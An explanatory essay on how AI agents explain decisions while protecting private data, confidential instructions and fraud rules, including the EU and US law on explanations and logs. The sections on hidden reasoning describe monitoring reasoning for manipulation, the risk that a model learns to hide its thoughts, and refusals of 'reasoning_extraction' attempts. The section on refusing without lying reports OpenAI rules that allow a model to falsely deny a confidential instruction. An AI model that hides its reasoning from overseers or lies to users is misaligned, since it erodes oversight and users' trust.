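An agent that can read a user's messages and past conversations will often know the real reason for a decision, and that reason may be private. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two examples from the 2026 Model Spec. In one, a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy in another conversation asks it to write to colleagues about changing the restaurant. The message should mention only "dietary restrictions". In the other, ChatGPT writes an invitation to ramen and mini-golf for the birthday of the user's friend Leo, who has recently stopped drinking, and doesn't mention his sobriety.

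The colleagues need some reason in order to choose another restaurant, so a general one replaces the private one. Leo's guests don't need a reason, so ChatGPT can leave it out.

When an agent relies on something it remembers about the user, hiding this from the user protects nobody and makes mistakes harder to correct. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user comparing job offers. The model may use a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

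An agent may need to treat the same fact differently for different readers. In an example Mowshowitz quotes, a user asks for chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. In OpenAI's preferred response, the agent tells the user about the old order and asks whether to add a note for the new restaurant. It would be wrong to ignore the allergy or to tell the restaurant about it without asking. Mowshowitz thinks the example is badly chosen because pad Thai normally comes with peanuts, so few people with a severe peanut allergy would order it.

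By his account, under the new rules the model should also use remembered information silently or naturally when possible. That could conflict with making assumptions visible. If the model ranks a job offer lower because of something the user said in spring, it should say so, though it doesn't need to mention that it remembered the name of the user's company.

#### Private data in the reasoning

An agent's full trace can still contain private details that were removed from its final message. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) tested models acting as personal agents and found that their reasoning frequently contained sensitive user data. More reasoning made the final answers more cautious but also put more private information into the reasoning, so an operator who checked only the answers would have seen an improvement.

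Encryption helps with this, but it also means that a person who shares a transcript can't see what the encrypted part contains. On four recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic therefore lets only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, reuse it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the restriction protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for people who copy models to carry on from a new account after a ban.

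Explanations can also reveal data about people outside the conversation. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) examines older explanation methods. Some score the influence of each input, and some of those scores helped an outsider work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Others point to similar records in the training data, which can reveal those records directly. A short explanation in prose usually gives away much less, but a bank's agent could still reveal another applicant's record by telling a customer, "We refused a similar loan to a dentist in your street."

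### Confidential instructions from the business

A business that deploys an agent gives it written instructions, which users normally don't see. The instructions may contain prices that are still under negotiation, the names of suppliers or months of work that a competitor could copy. OpenAI compares them to a training manual that customer service staff use to answer questions but don't hand to customers.

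Under the 2025 rules, a model may by default reveal to users its identity, its capabilities and which tools it has. By default, it may not reveal the text of its instructions or any paraphrase detailed enough for someone to reconstruct them.

In OpenAI's example, a shop instructs its agent not to give refunds, which need approval from a store associate, and to use empathetic language when telling customers so. The business allows the agent to share the refund rule but not the instruction about empathy. A customer who asks about refunds should learn that the agent can't authorise one and that a store associate can. Knowing about the empathy instruction wouldn't help the customer, and revealing it would probably embarrass the business.

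The model has to be more open with users when an instruction changes its answer. In another example, a developer tells the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. OpenAI wants the model to say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance as about 150 million kilometres. It doesn't have to reveal the developer's instruction, but if it gave only the kilometres, the user might think it had misunderstood the question.

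OpenAI forbids the model to mislead users by silently following an instruction, unless the business has expressly labelled that instruction confidential. A business could therefore remove much of this protection by adding a label. OpenAI's usage policies still prohibit some kinds of deception, but the user could not tell that such a policy applied.

The evidence of harm is weaker for leaked business instructions than for leaked personal data. OpenAI's documents explain why a business might want to keep its instructions secret but don't measure the losses from leaks. Some companies publish their instructions without obvious damage, so it seems reasonable to expect a business to mark the sentences that need protection instead of treating the whole text as secret. OpenAI encourages developers to do this.

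### Rules for detecting fraud and abuse

Detection rules become less useful when the people they are meant to catch learn them. Clubic describes an example from the 2026 Model Spec in which an agent may pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must stop if the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next. Criminals who impersonate suppliers often begin by announcing new bank details.

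If the agent explains that it stopped because the bank details changed, honest users learn exactly what to check and criminals learn almost nothing new. But a criminal who learns about the $5,000 limit can send an invoice for $4,900 to stay under it.

Keeping a limit secret only slows down a criminal who is trying to find it. Suppose a bank holds every payment above a secret limit between $0 and $10,000, and a criminal can see whether each payment goes through. The criminal can find the limit to within $10 in ten attempts by trying $5,000 and then halving the remaining range each time, since $10{,}000 / 2^{10}$ is about 9.8. If an explanation includes the limit, the criminal needs only one attempt. The bank therefore also needs to restrict the number of attempts or vary the limit.

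More detailed explanations give away more. Many fraud systems add up weighted warning signs into a score:

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_dx_d$$

Each $x$ is a fact about the payment, such as the age of the receiving account, each $w$ is the weight the bank gives it, and $b$ is a constant. If there are $d$ facts, a person who sees only scores needs $d+1$ well-chosen payments to work out the formula, or 31 payments for 30 facts, but needs only one payment if the explanation lists the score and every weight.

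Milli, Schmidt and colleagues found a similar effect for neural networks in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019). They needed far fewer queries to copy a model when explanations showed how sensitive its output was to each input than when they saw only its predictions. A bank can avoid this by naming one or two kinds of warning sign in words, without weights, and by giving similar explanations for similar payments.

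### Raw reasoning and distillation

In distillation, a company trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's reasoning can be more useful for this than its answers alone because it shows how to get from a problem to an answer. This fits Bhambri and colleagues' finding that most of their small models learned best from raw reasoning.

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, from users in September 2024. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the company explained that it wanted to be able to read the reasoning for signs of manipulation. That works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the reasoning to follow its policies, but it also didn't want users to see text that might violate them. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.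 The 2025 Model Spec mentions only possible "unaligned content" in the reasoning and "competitive reasons".

Anthropic made the opposite choice in February 2025, when it showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in raw form. It gave three reasons: users could understand and check answers more easily, researchers could look for contradictions between what the model thought and said, and many people would find the reasoning interesting. Anthropic also acknowledged disadvantages. The reasoning might be wrong, half-baked or colder in tone than the answers, and it might not represent what was going on in the model. People could study it to find ways around the model's safeguards. More speculatively, a model that learned in training that others would read its thoughts might begin to hide some of them. Anthropic called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider it for later models.

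Anthropic did so within three months, when it began using a second model to summarise long reasoning with Claude 4 in May 2025. Today no setting returns the raw text, so developers can get only a summary or nothing.

#### The 2026 restrictions

Anthropic has since added rules against attempts to get around the summaries. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. The developer receives the label "reasoning_extraction" with the refusal, which is better than an unexplained failure because a developer with a legitimate purpose can see what to change.

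A second rule, called preserved thinking, concerns the encrypted reasoning that developers send back during a long conversation. Anthropic's interface now returns an error if the instructions, tools or earlier messages sent with that reasoning have changed. Developers can choose to have the affected reasoning removed so that the conversation continues, but removing it can make the model generate many more tokens, which costs money.

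The rule applies to every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2. For four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. Many ordinary developers also have to adapt. For example, some agents shorten old parts of a conversation to save space, which can trigger the error, so Anthropic has built a tool that shortens them without triggering it.

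Anthropic gives both commercial and safety reasons for these rules. It says illicit distillation often happens on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting models can gain capabilities without the safeguards against cyber attacks and weapons development. This is plausible, since copying a model's problem-solving doesn't require copying its refusals. But Anthropic doesn't publish how much reasoning others have copied or how much it improved their models, so outsiders can't judge how well the restrictions work.

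#### Asking for reasons without asking for reasoning

Agents can still explain a lot under these restrictions. The aquarium agent can tell the teacher that it used the resident prices even though it didn't know where the group lives. A company that wanted to train a rival model would learn very little from that explanation. The raw reasoning would be much more valuable for training, since it might run to thousands of tokens and include failed attempts, checks and corrections.

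An application that asks the model to "print all your thoughts" may get a refusal, and few users would want to read the output if it worked. Asking for the sources, the actions and the assumptions that could change the result is safer and more useful. The software can build most of that explanation from the event trace, which belongs to the operator, without access to the model's private text. Some legitimate questions about reasons will probably still trigger refusals, and Anthropic gives no error rate.

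### Refusing without lying

An agent with a secret can refuse to answer, leave something out or say something false. OpenAI's 2025 rules rank the outcomes, from best to worst:

1. A good answer
2. A refusal
3. A lie of omission
4. A lie of commission, which means stating something false
5. Revealing the confidential information

OpenAI considers revealing a secret worse than making a false statement, though both are bad. Its example is a confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". If the user asks whether the instructions contain that word, the model should refuse to answer. If the user has phrased the questions so that even a refusal would reveal the answer, the model may falsely reply "no".

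OpenAI limits this permission to information that someone has explicitly marked as confidential and to users who are clearly trying to trick the model. If the developer has given the instruction without marking it confidential, the model should admit that it can't use the word. OpenAI expects the extreme cases to almost never occur in normal use.

Anthropic's constitution is stricter about false statements. It says Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, including through white lies or technically true but misleading statements. Claude may keep its instructions private and doesn't always have to explain a refusal, but it should be open about refusing and should not present a deliberately weaker answer as its best. Businesses that deploy Claude can restrict what it helps with, but they can't stop it from telling users when it can't help, so that they can look elsewhere.

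OpenAI and Anthropic differ on what a bot may say when a business wants to hide which model it uses. In an OpenAI example, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to deflect questions about the model. Fred may answer, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." Under Anthropic's constitution, a bot built on Claude may also use another name and decline to say which model it runs on, but it should not deny being Claude. In Mowshowitz's view, OpenAI relies more broadly on rules of action, and Anthropic on character and virtue.

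The 2026 Model Spec is clearer about invented reasons in at least one situation. In an example from Clubic, a user wants a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The agent may not invent a death in the family, and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Mowshowitz also welcomes a new section that tells the model to support human oversight and correction and to make its actions legible.

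#### When a refusal gives nothing away

An agent can often avoid the choice between lying and leaking. A refusal reveals a secret only if the agent is more likely to refuse when there is one. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the user's beliefs:

$$\frac{P(\text{secret} \mid \text{refusal})}{P(\text{no secret} \mid \text{refusal})} = \frac{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{secret})}{P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{no secret})} \times \frac{P(\text{secret})}{P(\text{no secret})}$$

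Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the instructions contain a certain word. If the agent always refuses when the word is there and refuses 10% of the time when it isn't, a refusal raises the user's estimate to 91%. If the agent refuses every question about the wording of its instructions, the estimate stays at 50%. OpenAI makes the same point about the first question in its example, where the model would have refused even without the secret instruction.

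A blanket refusal frustrates people who ask harmless questions, so it suits narrow subjects, such as the exact text of instructions or the exact limits in a fraud system. For those subjects it seems better than permission to lie, because people who know that an agent may falsely deny something to protect a secret have less reason to believe its other denials. The chemical example is harder, because an agent that refused every question about an unfamiliar procedure would be useless to chemists. Even there, the agent could refuse to assess any procedure of a certain kind and tell users that it does so.

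### A bank agent that holds a payment

Suppose a customer asks a bank's agent to pay a builder's invoice for $4,800, and the agent holds the payment. The invented record contains these facts:

- The builder's account number is different from the one the customer paid last month.
- A bank opened the new account nine days ago.
- Two other customers have reported the new account for fraud.
- The payment has a fraud score of 0.87, and the agent holds everything above 0.80.
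- The model's written reasoning includes a guess that the customer is elderly and easily misled.

The bank can decide what to explain in six steps.

1. **Identify the reader and the decision they face.** The customer has to decide whether the invoice is genuine. A fraud analyst has to decide whether to release the payment and whether to investigate the account. An attacker may also read the customer's explanation, either with a stolen password or by telling the customer on the phone to read it out. The agent can't tell these people apart, so it should write for the customer only what the bank can afford to let an attacker read.

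2. **Screen the explanation separately from the answer.** "Your payment is on hold" is harmless, but the reasons may not be. A filter that checked only the decision would miss the names of the two customers who made reports.

3. **Generalise before deleting.** The bank can't reveal the reports in detail, but it can say that it has other concerns about the account. This is the same move as turning a pregnancy into dietary restrictions.

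4. **Say that something is withheld.** Otherwise the customer may think that the changed account number is the only problem, and that a convincing story about a new bank account settles it.

5. **Never substitute a false reason.** "A technical fault has delayed your payment" would be polite and would reveal nothing. It could also lead the customer to pay the criminal from an account at another bank.

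6. **Keep the full record under restricted access.** The analyst needs it now, and an auditor may need it in a year.

The customer might then read this:

> We have held your payment of $4,800 to the builder. The account number on this invoice is different from the one you paid last month, and criminals often send false invoices with new bank details. We also have other concerns about this account, which we can't describe in detail because criminals could use the information. Please call the builder on a number you already had, not the one on the invoice, and then call us.

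| Record | What the customer learns | What the analyst learns | What an attacker learns from the customer's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed account number | That it changed | Both numbers and the dates of both invoices | That the bank compares account numbers, which is no surprise |
| Account opened nine days ago | Only that there are other concerns | The date | That something else looks wrong |
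| Two fraud reports | Only that there are other concerns | The reports | That the account may no longer be safe to use |
| Score and limit | Nothing | 0.87, 0.80 and the main factors | That this payment was over some limit |
| Written reasoning | Nothing | A summary, if the bank has requested one | Nothing |

A message about an invoice doesn't need to include the agent's guess that the customer is elderly, which would probably offend them. But someone at the bank should be able to find out whether the agent holds payments more often because of such guesses. If the bank deleted every awkward remark from the record, it would lose evidence of any such bias. To test whether age affects the agent's decisions, the bank could change the customer's age and run the agent again.

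#### Weighing a detail

For borderline details, the bank can compare the expected benefit with the expected harm. Let $q$ be the chance that an attacker reads the explanation, $B$ the value of the detail to an honest customer and $H$ the harm an attacker could do with it. Revealing the detail is worthwhile if

$$(1 - q) \times B > q \times H$$

Here are some invented values, with $q$ at 5%:

| Detail | $B$ | $H$ | $(1-q)B$ | $qH$ | Reveal? |
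| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The account number has changed | $300 | $50 | $285 | $2.50 | Yes |
| Two customers have reported this account | $200 | $5,000 | $190 | $250 | No |
| The bank has other concerns about this account | $150 | $500 | $142.50 | $25 | Yes |
| The agent holds payments that score above 0.80 | $1 | $2,000 | $0.95 | $100 | No |

A general sentence about other concerns keeps most of the benefit of a specific one and removes most of the harm, so it makes sense to try generalising a specific sentence before deleting it.

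The calculation works best for details about a single case, such as the reports on this account. An attacker who learns a limit that applies to every payment can tell others, so the bank should assume that if it tells one customer a detail that applies to many cases, that detail will become public.

#### Who can open the full record

Access to the record has to be restricted by role, not just by a password. The fraud analyst needs the events that led to this hold, but not the customer's pharmacy purchases from the same month. A developer looking for a software fault can usually work with masked names and account numbers. An auditor needs the true values, the version of the rules that applied on the day and a log of who has opened the record. The bank can keep sensitive content in a separate store, as OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems, and give each role access to the parts it needs.

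If the bank's agent runs on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, the bank can't read the raw reasoning, whatever its own access rules allow. It has the event trace and perhaps a summary. Under Anthropic's rules, the encrypted reasoning works only with the account that created it or a linked one, so a bank that changes accounts may be unable to use its old reasoning to continue a conversation. A bank that may need to explain its decisions later should save the inputs, rules and tool results itself.

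For agents whose actions have many side effects, OpenAI similarly recommends that the model summarise the key points first and offer a more detailed audit trail on request. When a payment is held, the customer's audit trail can't include everything in the bank's record, but it could include every action the agent took with the customer's money.

### Objections to secrecy

Customers pay for reasoning they can't read, and it can make up most of the bill. Suppose a model costs $25 per million tokens and uses 3,000 tokens of reasoning for a 60-token answer. The request costs 7.65 cents, and 98% of that pays for hidden text. Anthropic discloses that the number of tokens billed won't match the number a developer can see. Developers are paying for a better answer and can compare prices and results between models, but that doesn't help them check whether the token count is right or whether half the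 reasoning was unnecessary. A provider could let an outside auditor compare a sample of bills with the full reasoning, without giving the text to customers.

Critics also suspect that secrecy protects companies more than the public, and OpenAI does list competition among its reasons for it. Anthropic's argument about distillation is harder to classify, because stopping unauthorised copies is good for its business whether or not it also makes the world safer. A commercial reason isn't necessarily a bad one, but a company should say that it is commercial. The bank could test its own secrets by asking who would be worse off if the customer knew them. Revealing the fraud limit would harm other customers. But if the bank has told its agent to steer customers away from the complaints form, revealing that instruction would harm only the bank, which should not be able to withhold it on security grounds.

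Secrecy can also hide mistakes. The customer whose payment is on hold can't tell whether "other concerns" means two fraud reports or a typing error in a database. It helps to give the customer a clear way to reach someone who has access to the full record and can review and correct the decision, since no wording of the explanation solves this problem. How much of this a company may refuse depends partly on the law.

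Outside researchers lose more than customers do. In 2025 Anthropic described comparing a model's reasoning with its responses to look for deception, which outsiders can't do reliably from a summary alone. With preserved thinking, a researcher who changes one fact halfway through a run and tries to keep the reasoning before and after it will now get an error or lose part of the reasoning. They can still start a new run with the changed fact, so the price-list test for the aquarium agent remains possible. Developers could reduce this loss by giving vetted researchers access to raw reasoning under a contract. Developers would still control who studies them, which is a weakness, but this is better than giving no outsider access.

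The last objection, that open-weight models already show their reasoning, holds only for some purposes. Anyone can download and run DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's own gpt-oss-20b and read all of its reasoning, and a closed model that refuses to discuss a dangerous procedure doesn't prevent an open one from discussing it. But a company that wants to distil the strongest closed model gains little from reading a weaker one, so preventing distillation is still a reason to hide the stronger model's reasoning. Open models also can't reveal a bank's fraud limits or a customer's medical history unless somebody gives them that information. A bank that runs its agent on an open model can read all the reasoning and has to decide for itself how much to show and who may see the rest.

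## What the law requires to be explained and recorded

In the EU and the US, people who are refused credit have a right to reasons, and the lender must keep records that an authority can inspect.

Three sets of rules matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions. The EU AI Act adds duties to log what certain AI systems do, though most of these duties don't apply yet. In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit.

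### A refused phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it, and the company objected that this would reveal a trade secret. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that rated her credit standing as very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

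A Vienna court then appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the year surrounding hers, so that she could check the company's account.

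In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step counts as an explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right to an explanation. Someone subject to an automated decision may ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result, and they can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

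CK was therefore entitled to an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It had to be concise, easy to obtain and clear about which of her personal data the company had used. The company could not use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. For a credit profile, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is the same kind of statement as "$1,298 if nobody lives in the state".

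An explanation that a language model writes after the decision could be plausible, concise and intelligible, but it would not meet the "actually applied" standard unless it described how the system really used the data.

#### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

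This takes the final decision on disclosure away from the company, though it doesn't guarantee that the customer will get the formula. The company also needs a record complete enough to hand over. Someone can then compare the private formula with the public explanation, which nobody had done when CK received her very good score.

#### Limits of the right

The right to an explanation of the logic is clearest when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A decision can still meet this test when an employee signs it. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

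In March 2026 the Court ruled that a company may refuse an access request as abusive if it was made only to obtain compensation for an alleged breach, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access* reports. This would not normally apply to a borrower who wants to know why they were refused a loan.

### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including many in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. One entry covers assessing a person's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the agent that held the builder's payment would not be high-risk on this ground.

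Annex I covers a second group, AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For both groups, the Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys a loan-scoring system is a deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
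| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that help them interpret the output, know its limits and use the logs |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs and tell people that they are subject to it |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain an individual decision to the person it affects |

Article 12 is fairly general. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't, for example, require a credit system to record the text of every document an agent reads.

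The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this. Banks keep the logs with the other documents that financial services law requires. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of an Annex III system and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, if that person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It excludes systems for critical infrastructure.

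Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it should help an applicant if a loan officer read an AI recommendation and then refused the loan. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it remains secondary to the GDPR.

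#### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 13 and 26, along with the rules that classify systems as high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so on paper people have had the right to an explanation since then. But the right applies only if a system is high-risk, and the rules that decide this don't apply until December 2027. A refused borrower probably can't make much use of Article 86 before then, though this isn't explicit in the text.

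If a lender's system is already on the market or in use before the new date, the Act's high-risk duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could launch a scoring system in November 2027 and remain outside these rules for years if it doesn't significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

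The same amendments strengthen the authorities' powers. The EU's AI Office may order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises directly, explain them, and retain the data and documents it needs. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain records through the national bodies that supervise AI products.

### Four reasons at most, in practice

The US rule is more specific, and it long predates language models. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. A lender that refuses a consumer's application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application. It must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that citing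 internal policy or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This is only advice, so a lender can't drop a principal reason to stay at four.

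The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice has to mention it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can say "length of residence" without adding "too short". CK could expect a much fuller explanation from Dun & Bradstreet.

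The commentary also gives a method for choosing the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed:

$$g_i = s_i - \bar{s}_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the applicant's score on factor $i$ and $\bar{s}_i$ is the average score on that factor for applicants at or slightly above the passing mark. The factors with the most negative $g_i$ are the principal reasons. Lenders can instead use the average for all applicants, or another method that produces substantially similar results.

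#### What remains after the withdrawals

The CFPB once had specific guidance on AI. In a 2022 circular, it said that a lender could not excuse a violation on the grounds that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand, as the law firm Krieg DeVault notes. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons didn't accurately and specifically describe why the AI system had refused someone.

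The agency withdrew both in May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the first, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the second. The agency then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three main changes, concerning unintentional discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes. None of them removes the duty to give specific reasons.

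Even after the withdrawals, the regulation has no exception for AI, and its commentary still requires accurate reasons. But lenders no longer have an official answer to some awkward questions about new systems. The commentary discusses scoring systems, which assign points to factors, and "judgmental" systems, in which a person reviews the file. A language model that reads a file and recommends a refusal fits neither description well. It has no points to compare, and its written reasoning may not name the factors that influenced its recommendation.

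For this reason, a lender would be wise to let an agent collect the figures but leave the decision to a scoring system whose factors the lender can inspect.

### One refusal under three regimes

Suppose a bank works this way. Its agent reads an applicant's pay slips and bank statements and passes the figures to a scoring system. The passing mark is 200 points. If the total is lower, the agent sends a refusal, and no employee looks at the case. The applicant earns €2,500 a month. All the numbers are invented:

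| Factor | Applicant | Points | Average among people who just passed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 46% | 20 | 52 | −32 |
| Late payments in the past year | 1 | 30 | 38 | −8 |
| Time in current job | 14 months | 25 | 30 | −5 |
| Time at current address | 6 years | 45 | 40 | +5 |
| Savings | €4,000 | 50 | 42 | +8 |
| **Total** | | **170** | **202** | **−32** |

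#### The notice

If the applicant lived in Ohio and the amounts were in dollars, the core of the Regulation B notice could be very short:

> We are unable to approve your loan. The principal reasons are excessive obligations in relation to income, a late payment to another lender, and length of employment.

The bank would add a standard statement about discrimination and, if it had used a credit report, details about that report and any credit score. The three reasons are true of the scoring system and come from the three largest shortfalls. The applicant learns that debt was the problem but not which debts the bank counted.

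When the bank collects personal data from an applicant in Vienna for this kind of automated decision, the GDPR requires it to tell the applicant that the decision will be automated and to give meaningful information about the logic. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require the bank to tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system.

#### The fuller account

If the applicant in Vienna asks how the bank reached its decision, it could reply:

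> Our system refused your application automatically. It used your income, debts, late payments, time in your job, time at your address and savings. Your debts lowered the result most. We counted payments of €1,150 a month, including €400 for a car loan. If your payments had been €750 and everything else the same, you would have passed. You can correct these figures, tell us why you disagree and ask an employee to review the decision.

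Now the applicant can see the mistake, because they paid off the car loan last month. Their actual debt payments are €750, or 30% of their income. The bank's scoring system gives this 55 points instead of 20, which raises the total to 205.

The American notice was accurate about the factors, but it gave the applicant little chance of finding this error. The sentence about the car loan let the applicant find it without needing the formula, as the sentence about residency did in the aquarium case.

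If the bank regards its points table as a trade secret, it can leave the table out of the letter. But if the applicant disputes how much they are entitled to know, the bank has to show the table to the authority or the court.

If a loan officer had really made the decision after considering the agent's recommendation, the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic might not apply. Article 86 would then matter more. It would require the bank to explain that an AI system had calculated the score and recommended refusal, that an employee had made the decision, and what the main elements of that decision were.

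#### The retained log

The bank's own record could contain this:

```
09:14:02  application   ref. 20871, 12,000 euros over 4 years
09:14:05  file read     bank statement: "CAR LOAN, FINAL PAYMENT 400.00"
09:14:09  extraction    monthly debt payments 1,150 (car loan: 400)
09:14:10  scoring       version 3.2; points 20, 30, 25, 45, 50; total 170
09:14:11  decision      refuse (passing mark 200); no human review
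09:14:15  notice sent   reasons: debt/income, late payment, employment
```

The second and third lines show where the error arose. The bank statement described the car payment as the final one, but the agent counted it as a continuing debt. The scoring system then worked correctly with the wrong figure. An authority could use the same record to look for other applicants the agent had treated this way.

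These are the main duties side by side:

| | GDPR | AI Act, from December 2027 | Regulation B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without a request | Notice of automated decisions and their logic | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | Specific reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them |
| On request | Concise account of how the system used this person's data | The AI system's role and the decision's main elements | The reasons, if the lender hasn't already given them |
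| For authorities | Access to the information they need | Logs, normally for at least six months | Application, information used and notice, normally for 25 months |

None of these rules clearly requires the bank to keep the model's written reasoning, and a bank that uses a closed model may never have had it. For this dispute, the bank statement, the extracted figures and the version of the scoring system are more useful than that reasoning. A bank that used OpenTelemetry's default settings would have a record that the agent read a file, but no record of the words "final payment".

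### Shopping, research and other ordinary tasks

Most of what agents do falls outside these duties. The aquarium agent got a price wrong, but it didn't assess anyone for credit, a job or a public service. So Regulation B doesn't apply, the system isn't high-risk, and the GDPR gives the teacher no right to an explanation of why the agent chose the resident prices. The same is normally true when an agent compares laptops or writes a report on electric cars.

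But agents aren't exempt as a class. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" among the technologies that testing bodies may be qualified to assess, but whether a particular agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use. A research agent that summarises articles about a company is outside the high-risk rules, though the same agent may well fall under them if an employer uses it to rank that company's former staff for a vacancy. Similarly, a lender must by law give reasons for refusing to finance a sofa, while a shopping agent doesn't have to give any for recommending it.

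Private users have few duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the Act's exemption for people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. The exemption covers someone who asks an agent to plan a holiday, but it doesn't release the company that supplies the agent from its obligations.

Two lighter duties can still apply to everyday agents in the EU. Since August 2026, the AI Act's transparency rules have covered systems that interact directly with people, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes. Users must generally be able to tell they are dealing with AI. They can also ask a company that controls their personal data for a copy of it, which may include parts of an event trace. The teacher could then get the request they typed and perhaps the agent's reply, but no one would have to add the missing sentence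 about residency.
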